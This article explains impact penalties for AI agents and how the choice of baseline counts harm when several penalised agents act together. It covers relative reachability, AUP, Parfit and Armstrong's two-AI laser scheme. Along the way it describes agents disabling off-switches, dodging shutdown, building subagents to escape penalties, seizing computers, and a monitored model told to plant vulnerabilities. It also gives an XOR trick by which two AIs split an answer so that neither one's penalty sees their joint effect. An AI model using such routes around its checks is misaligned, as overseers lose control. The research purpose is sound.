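# Impact baselines when several penalised AI agents act at once

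## How an impact penalty works and what it compares against

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task did not require and that the designer did not think to forbid. The penalty measures change against a baseline, usually the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Researchers worked out the main baselines for a single agent between 2018 and 2020. When several penalised agents act in the same place, "if the agent had done nothing" does not specify what the other agents do in the imagined world. Depending on what the designer assumes the other agents do, the penalties may count damage that the agents cause together once, several times or not at all.

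### The penalised reward

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. Most proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out. At time step $t$ the agent finds the world in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, and receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

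In one of their examples, a robot must get from point A to point B as fast as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The robot receives the task reward $r$ for making the trip. The baseline state $s'$ is what the real room is compared with, for example the room as it would be if the robot had stood still, with the vase intact. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two as a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the robot loses per unit of deviation.

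Suppose, for illustration, that reaching B gives a reward of 1, that the time lost walking round the vase subtracts 0.1, and that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5. At $\beta=1$ the short route yields 0.5 and the detour 0.9, so the robot walks round. At $\beta=0.1$ the short route yields 0.95 and the detour still yields 0.9, so the robot breaks the vase. The formula has no term for the vase's value. The designer relies on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes that the task needs, as in Krakovna and colleagues' other example, a robot whose job is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop the robot from making the omelette, however large the reward.

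The penalty's weight is hard to set where small actions have large consequences. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action takes the world far from the baseline. A high weight then stops the agent from acting, while a low one may allow real damage along with harmless changes.

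Doing nothing also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues assume a no-op action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had earlier proposed imagining a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions differ slightly, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings (a parked robot may block a corridor).

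### Baselines for a single agent

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t=s_0$, the world as it was when the agent began. It works where the agent is the only source of change. Elsewhere it charges the agent for things it had no part in, even, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, remark, the moving hands of a clock. The fault that follows is interference: the agent gains by stopping the rest of the world from changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to test for it, a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under a starting-state penalty it knocks the dish off, because a meal, once eaten, is an irreversible departure from $s_0$. (Where the changes come from other agents, this incentive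 also goes by the name of clinginess.)

The inaction baseline, $s'_t=s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot isn't penalised for the meal. But this baseline introduces a new fault called offsetting, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for in order to avoid the penalty. In a second grid world, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the robot earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after the rescue the robot is penalised at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. The robot does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

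Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t=s_t^{(t-1)}$, to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The robot is penalised for the rescue only once, when it happens, because the baseline afterwards includes the rescued vase. But a comparison this short misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, it would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing on the last step. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the designer runs the real world and the one without the last action forward, with the agent idle in both, and compares the futures. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the robot receives the penalty when it puts the vase down.

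Rollouts create another problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Some offsetting, such as closing the door, is therefore desirable, but the stepwise baseline removes it along with the undesirable kind. They also observe that inaction can be disastrous. For example, a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. A baseline is therefore not necessarily a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact rather than a value against which to judge performance.

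### Measuring the deviation

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts lost options. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps the best route takes, down to 0 if no route exists. For each of the world's $N$ states $y$, the measure takes how much harder $y$ is to reach from the present state than from the baseline state, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results:

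$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac1N\sum_{y}\big[R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the world consists of two vases, which the robot can break but not mend, and there is no discount for distance. All four possible states are reachable while both vases are intact. After the robot breaks one vase, two states are still reachable, a deviation of 0.5. After it breaks both, only one is, a deviation of 0.75. A cruder measure that checks only whether the baseline state is still reachable gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other.

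Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_K$, which may be random, and measure how far an action changes its ability to pursue each. Write $Q_{R_k}(s,a)$ for the total future reward, by the standard of $R_k$, that the agent could collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\varnothing$ for the no-op. Then

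$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|Q_{R_k}(s,a)-Q_{R_k}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)},$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$ and $\text{SCALE}(s)$, usually the sum of the $Q_{R_k}(s,\varnothing)$, keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The absolute value means that gains in ability cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind: an agent that dodges its own shutdown has kept abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counted only losses would let it do so for free.

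In their grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The one-step version failed a test with an off-switch, though, because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. If the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, disabling it at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ to an auxiliary goal of staying on, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Waiting one step is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the optimal continuation disables the switch on the next step. At their default of $\gamma=0.996$, these values are 250 and 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. They again propose rollouts as the remedy.

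AUP and relative reachability both track only what the penalised agent itself can attain, which leaves another gap once a second agent can exist. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reports an argument that an agent penalised for increasing its abilities can get around the penalty by building a subagent outside its control, because the penalty does not count the subagent's abilities.

### Where such penalties stand now

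Interest among alignment researchers has cooled. Alexander Turner, first author of the AUP paper, wrote in his 2022 retrospective *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that AUP is "pointless for AGI alignment" (artificial general intelligence) and that he should have left impact measures much earlier, though he still admired the caution that a single random objective could produce in complicated environments. Newer papers still use components of impact penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests an explicit side-effect penalty on agents built from large language models that do one another favours. With the penalty, the share of favours set up as traps that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The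 agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% against 77.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less. The penalty applies directly to favours that harm the absent team, so the designers don't have to choose an inaction baseline, but they must know the harm in advance.

The most direct recent descendant of AUP is a method that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call Calibrated Collective Oversight. It keeps the sum of absolute differences but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, each a function $q_j$ that scores proposed actions. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a safety heuristic or anything else that outputs a number. The penalty on action $a$ is $\sum_j|q_j(s,a)-q_j(s,a_0(s))|$, where $a_0(s)$ is a designated cautious action, and the agent picks the action with the highest own score minus $\lambda_t$ times the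 penalty. The weight then adjusts itself:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after the step, $\alpha$ the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ a step size. The weight rises when harm exceeds $\alpha$ and falls when it is below $\alpha$. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

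The penalty was tested on 300 real software problems. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability, and ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. With a target of 5%, a sabotaged patch went through in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without the penalty. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, not far above the 12.0% the agent solved by always submitting its most minimal attempt.

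The method handles only one acting agent, despite the word "collective". Overman and Bayati write that the overseers "evaluate but do not act", so the sum combines several evaluations of one action. Their proof also assumes that the cautious action, $a_0$, is harmless in every state. With a second agent, that assumption can fail, because the second agent's actions may lead to harm while the first takes $a_0$. The guarantee depends on a large enough weight bringing the harm to zero, but in that case no increase in the first agent's weight would do so.

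### Whose inaction

The single-agent work treats other agents as part of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues list their actions next to the forces of nature as sources of change, and Turner and colleagues write that stepwise inaction aims to allow for the responses of agents "implicitly present in the environment", such as humans. This is reasonable when the other agents' behaviour is a given, but less so when they are penalised too and the same designer is trying to shape their behaviour. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies groups in which agents do little or no damage alone but cause harm through their joint actions. For such a group, the designer has to decide whether inaction begins at the start or at the last step, and which agents are assumed to be inactive.

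To write the second choice down, number the agents 1 to $n$. Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ be their joint action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $H(a)$ the harm that results, as a single number. Let $\varnothing_i$ mean that agent $i$ takes the no-op, $\varnothing_{-i}$ that everyone else does, and $\varnothing$ without a subscript that all of them do. The individual inaction baseline imagines that agent $i$ does nothing while the others act as they do, and the charge to agent $i$ is

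$$C_i^{\text{ind}}(a)=H(a_i,a_{-i})-H(\varnothing_i,a_{-i}).$$

The others-off baseline measures agent $i$'s effect on the assumption that the others are inactive:

$$C_i^{\text{off}}(a)=H(a_i,\varnothing_{-i})-H(\varnothing).$$

This alters both sides of the comparison, so the harm that actually occurred, $H(a)$, need not appear in it at all. The joint inaction baseline imagines that all the penalised agents do nothing:

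$$C_i^{\text{joint}}(a)=H(a)-H(\varnothing).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $i$, so each agent is charged the whole difference unless the designer adds a rule for dividing it. The names "individual inaction", "others-off" and "joint inaction" are descriptive labels, not established terms. When $n=1$, all three formulas reduce to $H(a)-H(\varnothing)$, so single-agent work did not need to distinguish them. Any of the charges can be negative when an agent prevents harm. A designer following relative reachability would set such values to zero, and one following AUP would take the absolute value.

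The individual inaction baseline is similar to the counterfactual baseline used in multi-agent learning. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a counterfactual baseline that holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the group's expected return over the actions agent $i$ might have taken under its own policy. Agent $i$'s credit for the shared reward is the difference between the actual return and this average. Using only the no-op instead of averaging over actions, and measuring harm instead of return, would give $C_i^{\text{ind}}$.

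The formulas treat a single simultaneous move, where "the others act as they do" has only one meaning. Over many steps, it could mean that the others repeat the exact actions they took in the real world, or that they follow the same policies and react to a world in which agent $i$ stands idle. For example, if a robot normally steps aside for agent $i$, under the first reading it still steps aside even though agent $i$ never comes. Under the second, it walks straight on and may hit the vase. Inaction rollouts raise the same issue for the future, since the designer must also decide whether the other agents keep working during the rollout.

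## Two robots and one vase: what each baseline charges

Take two robots in a room with a vase worth 10. Each robot either acts on the vase or takes the no-op. Write $H(1,1)$ for the harm when both act, $H(1,0)$ when only robot 1 acts, $H(0,1)$ when only robot 2 acts, and $H(0,0)=0$ when neither does. If both act, the three baselines give robot 1 the charges

$$C_1^{\text{ind}}=H(1,1)-H(0,1),\qquad C_1^{\text{off}}=H(1,0)-H(0,0),\qquad C_1^{\text{joint}}=H(1,1)-H(0,0),$$

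and robot 2's charges are the same with the roles swapped. The penalty weight is 1, so a robot that "pays 10" loses 10 units of reward. How much each robot pays depends on how the two effects combine.

### Four ways for two effects to combine

Suppose first that the vase is heavy and topples only if both robots push it. This is threshold harm, with $H(1,1)=10$ and all other values 0. Under the individual inaction baseline, robot 1 stands idle in the imagined world while robot 2 pushes, and the vase survives. Robot 1's penalty is therefore $10-0=10$. Robot 2 receives the same penalty, so the total is 20 for a vase worth 10. Under the others-off baseline, a lone push does nothing, so each robot's penalty is 0 even though the vase breaks. The joint inaction baseline compares the broken vase with a whole one, so each robot's penalty is 10.

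If the vase is light enough for either push to knock it over, the harm is redundant, with $H(1,0)=H(0,1)=H(1,1)=10$. Had robot 1 stood idle, robot 2 would still have broken the vase, and vice versa, so the individual inaction charge is $10-10=0$ for each robot. The others-off charge is 10 for each, since either push alone breaks the vase. The joint charge is again 10 for each.

With additive harm, each robot chips the rim and each chip takes 5 off the vase's value, whatever the other robot does. The individual inaction charge is $10-5=5$ and the others-off charge is $5-0=5$. Under either baseline, the two robots' charges sum to the true damage of 10. The joint charge is 10 for each robot, so each is charged for both chips.

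To see what happens when effects cancel out, suppose the designer penalises the distance between the vase's actual position and its position in the baseline world, instead of breakage. Robot 1 slides the vase 5 cm to the right and robot 2 slides it 5 cm to the left, so it ends where it began. If robot 1 had done nothing, the vase would now be 5 cm to the left of its starting position, so robot 1 gets a penalty of 5. Robot 2 gets the same penalty for the same reason. The others-off baseline also gives each robot a penalty of 5, because either robot alone would have moved the vase. Only the joint baseline gives a penalty of 0.

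In the cancelling case, the charge depends on the deviation measure. If the designer defined harm as the vase's distance from its original place and charged the difference in harm, the individual inaction charge would be $0-5=-5$, so each robot would earn a credit for undoing the other's push. The same difference would give a charge of 0 under relative reachability and 5 under AUP.

| How the effects combine | One robot acts | Both act | Individual inaction: each (sum) | Others-off: each (sum) | Joint inaction: each (sum) |
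|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold harm | 0 | 10 | 10 (20) | 0 (0) | 10 (20) |
| Redundant harm | 10 | 10 | 0 (0) | 10 (20) | 10 (20) |
| Additive harm | 5 | 10 | 5 (10) | 5 (10) | 10 (20) |
| Cancelling effects (distance) | 5 | 0 | 5 (10) | 5 (10) | 0 (0) |

The individual inaction baseline double-counts threshold harm and misses redundant harm. The others-off baseline does the reverse. Both are correct when harms add up, and both penalise a change that never happened when the effects cancel. The joint baseline never misses real damage, but it counts all of it twice, or $n$ times with $n$ robots. Dividing by $n$ would correct the total but would not settle which robots should be penalised.

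That question is most awkward when one robot stays idle. Let robot 1 knock over the light vase while robot 2 does nothing. Under individual inaction robot 1 pays 10 and robot 2 pays 0, because replacing robot 2's no-op with a no-op alters nothing. The others-off baseline gives the same result. Under joint inaction both pay 10. In general, when agent $i$ is idle,

$$C_i^{\text{joint}}=H(\varnothing_i,a_{-i})-H(\varnothing),$$

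which is the entire effect of everyone else. Robot 2 can lower this charge only by stopping robot 1, so the joint baseline brings back the clinginess of the starting-state baseline. Dividing the charge by two would still leave the idle robot paying 5 for a vase it never touched.

### The same sums in credit for good outcomes

The double counting in the threshold row of the table also occurs with benefits instead of harms, when people measure the good they do by their counterfactual contributions. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each put $1,000 into a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. If either donor withdrew, the benefit would disappear, so each can claim all 15 units, and their claims sum to 30, twice the actual benefit.

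The redundant row resembles the case of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so neither gets any credit on this way of counting. Sempere also imagines ten people who each replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model, where the first release does all the damage, put at 10 million units. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would have caused the same damage, so the ten individual charges sum to 0.

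Dividing each person's counterfactual contribution by the number of people corrects the sum for Alice and Bob, since half of 15 is 7.5, but not for Newton and Leibniz, since half of 0 is 0. So no constant factor corrects the individual inaction baseline in both cases. A designer would need to know beforehand how the agents' effects combine.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The pattern in the table extends to any number of agents. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ robots, suppose all of them act, and write $H(S)$ for the harm when only the robots in the set $S$ act. The total harm to account for is $T=H(N)-H(\varnothing)$. Let the robots start acting one at a time, in any order, and let $m_k$ be the harm that the $k$-th robot adds when it joins:

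$$m_k=H(\{1,\dots,k\})-H(\{1,\dots,k-1\}).$$

When these are added up, each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\sum_k m_k=T$.

Now suppose that a robot never adds more harm when more of the others are already acting. (Mathematicians call such a function submodular.) A robot then adds most when it joins first, which gives the others-off charge $H(\{k\})-H(\varnothing)$. It adds least when it joins last, after everyone else, which gives the individual inaction charge $H(N)-H(N\setminus\{k\})$. Its actual place in the order lies somewhere between these extremes, so

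$$C_k^{\text{ind}}\le m_k\le C_k^{\text{off}}.$$

Summing over all the robots gives

$$\sum_k C_k^{\text{ind}}\;\le\;T\;\le\;\sum_k C_k^{\text{off}}.$$

If instead a robot never adds less harm when more of the others are acting, it adds the most when it joins last and the least when it joins first, so both inequalities reverse. If both conditions hold, the harms are additive and all three quantities are equal. Redundant harm gives $0\le10\le20$, and threshold harm gives $20\ge10\ge0$.

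Two of Sempere's charity examples show the same thing with less extreme numbers. In one, a charity spends $1 million on bednets and attracts $400,000 from a foundation that would otherwise have spent the money on something half as valuable. The total value is $1.4 million, but the counterfactual contributions are $1.2 million for the charity and $0.4 million for the foundation, or $1.6 million together. In the others-off calculation, the charity alone achieves $1 million and the foundation alone $0.2 million, or $1.2 million together. The total lies between the two sums, as it must when each party adds more in the other's presence.

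In the other example, the charity's $1 million displaces $500,000 that a government department would have spent on nets, and the department spends that money on something half as valuable. The total value is $1.25 million. The counterfactual contributions sum to $1 million, while the others-off figures, $1 million and $0.5 million, sum to $1.5 million. The order reverses because each party now adds less when the other is present.

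The inequality applies to signed differences in harm, so it can fail when the designer uses absolute values or distances and some robots undo what others do. In the cancelling case, signed charges satisfy the inequality, with $-10\le0\le10$, but the distance-based individual charges sum to $+10$, which is more than the total of 0.

The other limit is that many situations fit neither condition. Suppose it takes two pushes to topple the vase and three robots push. The first push adds no harm, the second adds 10 and the third adds none, so the added harm rises and then falls. If any one robot had stood idle, the other two would still have broken the vase, so each robot's individual inaction charge is 0. Any one robot pushing alone would have left the vase standing, so each robot's others-off charge is also 0. Any group with more members than the damage requires, none of whom could do any damage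 alone, would escape both charges.

### Parfit on harm that nobody makes worse

Philosophers discussed these cases decades before anyone designed an impact penalty. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described five "mistakes in moral mathematics", two of which concern how to count one person's part in a joint effect.

Parfit concludes that an act's benefit is the difference it makes, meaning what happens if you do it compared with what happens if you act otherwise. It is a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of the total instead. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform provide enough weight to raise the lift and save them all. You and three others are the only possible rescuers, but you could go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Your equal share of the miners is 25 lives, so by that measure you should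 save the fifty, and the hundred drown. Measured by the difference you make, you save a hundred by joining, and so does each of the other three. The credits sum to 400 for 100 lives, which Parfit does not regard as an objection, because each rescuer saves the hundred with the others' help.

Parfit's test is the individual inaction baseline applied to people, with the alternative act in place of the no-op. It also suggests a defence of the table's threshold row. The charges there sum to 20 for a vase worth 10, but either robot could have saved the full 10 by not acting. Whether the double count is an error depends on whether the designer wants the charges to add up to the damage or each charge to match the difference that robot makes. *Shapley values* starts from the first goal and Parfit from the second. A recent blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), argues,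 like Parfit, that two people whose actions jointly save two lives should each think of themselves as saving two. It stipulates that each would have acted whatever the other did. Without that stipulation, removing one person might also remove the other's action, and the comparison would no longer hold the other person fixed.

Parfit's difference test can miss redundant harm. In his Case One, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the outcome worse given what the other does, so by the difference test neither harms him. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. He calls the assumption that only these effects count the Second Mistake. He argues that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

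That remedy resembles the joint inaction baseline, and Parfit anticipated the problem of the idle robot. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have survived, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit therefore restricts the group to the *smallest* one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In Case One this is X and Y. When robot 1 breaks the light vase and robot 2 stands idle, the smallest group is robot 1 alone, so robot 2 receives no penalty. This restriction amounts to a joint inaction baseline that switches off only the robots whose inaction is needed to prevent the damage.

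The restriction fails when the group is too large. In Parfit's example, five people stand on the platform that needs four. Any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups and no reason to choose one over another. Three robots toppling a vase that needs two pushes pose the same problem, because any two of them could have saved it by not pushing. Parfit's later answer for such groups depends on what each member had reason to believe. People who know there are already enough rescuers have no moral reason to join, but those who join when they could not have foreseen the surplus do what they ought to do.

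### A reply, and Parfit's change of mind

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, argues that the appeal to the group fails by Parfit's own standard. To find out whether X's shot harms the victim, Parfit compares the real world with the nearest one in which X doesn't shoot, and in that world Y still does. Petersson applies the same test to the pair of shots. The pair fails to occur if X alone shoots, if Y alone shoots, or if neither does. The nearest of these worlds is one where only one shot is missing, and the victim still dies there. So by this test the pair doesn't harm him either. Parfit can conclude that it does only by assuming that without the pair there would have been no shot at all.

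The objection weakens Parfit's explanation more than it would weaken a penalty. A designer can stipulate the joint inaction baseline as a reference point because the broken vase counts as an impact when measured against it, without claiming that the baseline is what would have happened had the robots not acted together. But Petersson's argument removes one justification for the joint baseline. It does not follow from the individual baseline by replacing "the robot" with "the robots", so a designer who wants it has to argue for it separately.

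Petersson's own account is causal. Each shooter starts a process that leads towards the death and would produce it if the other shot did not. The act belongs to the group because of that tendency, which can make the act wrong even though the victim would have died anyway. For redundant harm, this account is close to the others-off charge, which also depends on what one push does when nothing else intervenes.

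The account also covers causes that nobody intends. Petersson describes a man who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, which kills him exactly when the poison would have. Neither event leaves him worse off given the other, yet both seem bad for him. Under the joint inaction baseline, however, robot 1's penalty depends on what the other cause is. If robot 1 pushes the light vase just as an earth tremor shakes it off the shelf, robot 1 receives no penalty, because the tremor also happens in the baseline world. If a second penalised robot replaces the tremor, robot 1 receives a penalty of 10 for the same push and the same broken vase.

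Other philosophers deny that there is anything to explain. Frank Jackson, whose objections Petersson reports, holds that someone who judges only by consequences should accept that neither shooter makes things worse. If X holds fire, Y does all the killing instead of half of it, and caring about that difference means caring about who kills rather than how many die. Jackson adds that in any realistic version X could not be certain that Y's shot would succeed, and that if the two planned the killing together, each made a difference at the planning stage. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman 2024), a collection of preprints, Torpman argues that wanting to avoid blame for contributing to a harm can give someone a reason to hold back, even where holding back seems to change nothing.

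Parfit (1988) withdraws the appeal to groups in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, saying that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He separates what is right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe, and says only the second can guide a decision. If X and Y shoot without knowing of each other, each has every reason to think he is ending a life, which is enough to condemn each individually. If they colluded, each did wrong when he agreed, because agreeing made it likely that the other would shoot. If each merely expects the other to fire, holding back can't make things worse and might make them better, so each should hold back if there is even the slightest chance that the other will too.

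The draft also keeps the objection to equal shares, in a form that matches the inequality above. Parfit distinguishes an act's average effect, the total divided by the number of people acting, from its marginal effect, what one more act adds. Where they differ, he says, the marginal effect is the one that counts. For $n$ identical robots, the average is $T/n$ and the marginal effect of the last robot to join is the individual inaction charge. The charges therefore add up to less than the total exactly when the marginal effect is below the average.

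Parfit's later view suggests charging a robot for the difference it should have expected to make. If robot 1 has reason to believe that robot 2 will push with probability $p$, the expected harm from its own push is

$$p\,[H(1,1)-H(0,1)]+(1-p)\,[H(1,0)-H(0,0)].$$

For redundant harm this is $10(1-p)$, and for threshold harm it is $10p$. At $p=\tfrac12$ each robot is charged 5 in both cases, so two robots with that belief are together charged exactly 10, the full penalty for the vase. With two agents, this is also the Shapley value. At $p=1$ the formula gives the individual inaction charge, so again neither robot is charged for redundant harm. Parfit's argument from single acts does not cover this case either. When each shooter is certain that the other will shoot, he appeals to their motives, which the formula has no term for. Robots running identical software could be nearly that certain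 about each other.

At $p=0$ the formula gives the others-off penalty, so a robot under the others-off baseline receives the penalty it would expect under individual inaction if it were sure that the other robot was idle. When two robots push the heavy vase, each sure that the other is idle, each expects no penalty, and the vase breaks.

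## Two AIs aim one laser, each assuming the other is off

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed deliberately using the gap that lets two robots break the heavy vase without a penalty. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it if someone worked out where to aim. An AI with a strong impact penalty will not give the answer, because saving the planet is an enormous change. Armstrong therefore split the task between two AIs. One supplies the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each AI's reward and penalty count only in worlds where the other AI is off.

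The fuller version comes from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* by Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), which Armstrong shared online in 2017. They call the penalised reward utility and define it as $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is the task reward, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. Because $u$ is capped while $R$ can grow without limit, the AI cannot offset the penalty for a huge impact by earning a huge task reward.

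They also consider simpler ways to get useful work out of such an AI. Designers could lower $\mu$ until the AI starts to act, but the first setting at which it acts may already be dangerous. Designers could also exempt the AI's message from the penalty, but then nothing limits what the message contains. With two AIs, the penalty still applies to the coordinates.

### How each AI reasons

Call the AIs Alice and Bob. Event $X$ switches Alice on and event $Y$ switches Bob on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that such an event could be a signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "Bob is off" ($\neg Y$) then has a definite physical meaning and a probability above zero. Alice's utility is

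$$U_A=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } Y,\\ u_A-\mu R_A & \text{if } \neg Y,\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $u_A$ rewards the correct x-coordinate, and $R_A$ compares the world in which only Alice is on with the world in which both AIs are off. The expected utility of an action $\alpha$ is therefore

$$P(Y)\,c+P(\neg Y)\,\mathbb{E}[u_A-\mu R_A\mid \alpha,\neg Y].$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the correct x-coordinate earns a reward of 1, deflecting the asteroid counts as an impact of 100, $\mu=1$ and $c=0$. Bob's signal fails once in 1,000 times. If Bob is on, Alice gets 0 whatever it does, so its choice depends only on the case where Bob is off. In that case there is no y-coordinate and the laser misses, so supplying the correct x-coordinate has no impact and still earns the reward of 1. The expected utility is 0.001 for supplying it and 0 for withholding it, so Alice supplies it.

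Bob supplies the y-coordinate for the same reason. If Alice's signal is equally reliable, both AIs are on with probability $0.999^2$, or about 99.8%, and in that case the laser hits the asteroid. Alice may know that this will probably happen, but that doesn't change its choice, because nothing that happens while Bob is on affects its utility.

The penalty still limits what Alice can do alone. If Alice escaped from its computer or hid something dangerous in its output, the damage would occur even if Bob were off. If the impact were 50, supplying the coordinate that way would have an expected utility of $0.001\times(1-50)=-0.049$, which is worse than doing nothing.

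The reward, like the penalty, has to count only when Bob is off. Suppose only the penalty had that condition, and Alice could raise its expected reward from 0.9 to 1 by seizing extra computers, at an impact of 50. The extra reward of 0.1 would count in every world, but the penalty would count only in the one world in 1,000 where Bob is off. The penalty would therefore average 0.05, and Alice would seize the computers. With the condition on both, the average gain shrinks to 0.0001 and the penalty stays at 0.05, so Alice would not seize them.

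### A blind spot used on purpose

Let $H$ now stand for the size of a change, good or bad. In the laser case, $H(1,1)=100$ and the other three values are 0. As with the heavy vase, the others-off baseline gives Alice no penalty, while the individual inaction and joint inaction baselines would give it a penalty of 100. Under either inaction baseline, an AI that expected the other to answer would lose 99 by answering, so it would not answer and the asteroid would hit. Armstrong's design therefore works only with the others-off baseline, which misses threshold effects.

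The penalty would also be 0 if the two outputs together caused a disaster. Alice is indifferent to worlds where Bob is on, so it has no incentive either to cause such a disaster or to avoid one. The designers have to choose a task in which the only important effect the two outputs can have together is the intended one.

The method also requires that one coordinate be useless without the other. Armstrong wrote that with Bob's answer missing "the laser will certainly miss its target", but one reader replied that Alice must give some probability to people finding the y-coordinate elsewhere. If that probability is $q$, the expected penalty for a correct x-coordinate is $100q$ in the example above, and Alice stays silent once $q$ exceeds 1%, which it easily could with an asteroid approaching. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, for a single AI, that people who find it off will probably try to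 switch it on again. If Alice expects them to restart Bob, the x-coordinate has its full impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point to separate methods for making an AI ignore such attempts.

Another reader pointed out that Alice's penalty counts only worlds in which the asteroid hits Earth, so it misses any harm that would appear only afterwards. For example, an AI could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, recruiting only people who won't ask for their money back before the asteroid hits. In the real world, the laser stops the asteroid and the investors lose their savings.

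### Splitting a yes-or-no answer

A pair of coordinates splits easily into two parts that are useless alone, but most answers do not. A reader of Armstrong's proposal found a way to split even a yes-or-no answer by using a second question. Let $Q$ be the answer people want, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let $K$ be the answer to an unimportant question that both AIs can solve reliably, that humans cannot solve, and that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Alice outputs the exclusive-or of the two, $Q\oplus K$, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Bob outputs $K$. Each assumes that the other's output is a coin flip. People recover $Q$ by taking the exclusive-or of the two outputs.

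| Wanted answer $Q$ | Filler answer $K$ | Alice's bit $Q\oplus K$ | Bob's bit $K$ | Combined bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

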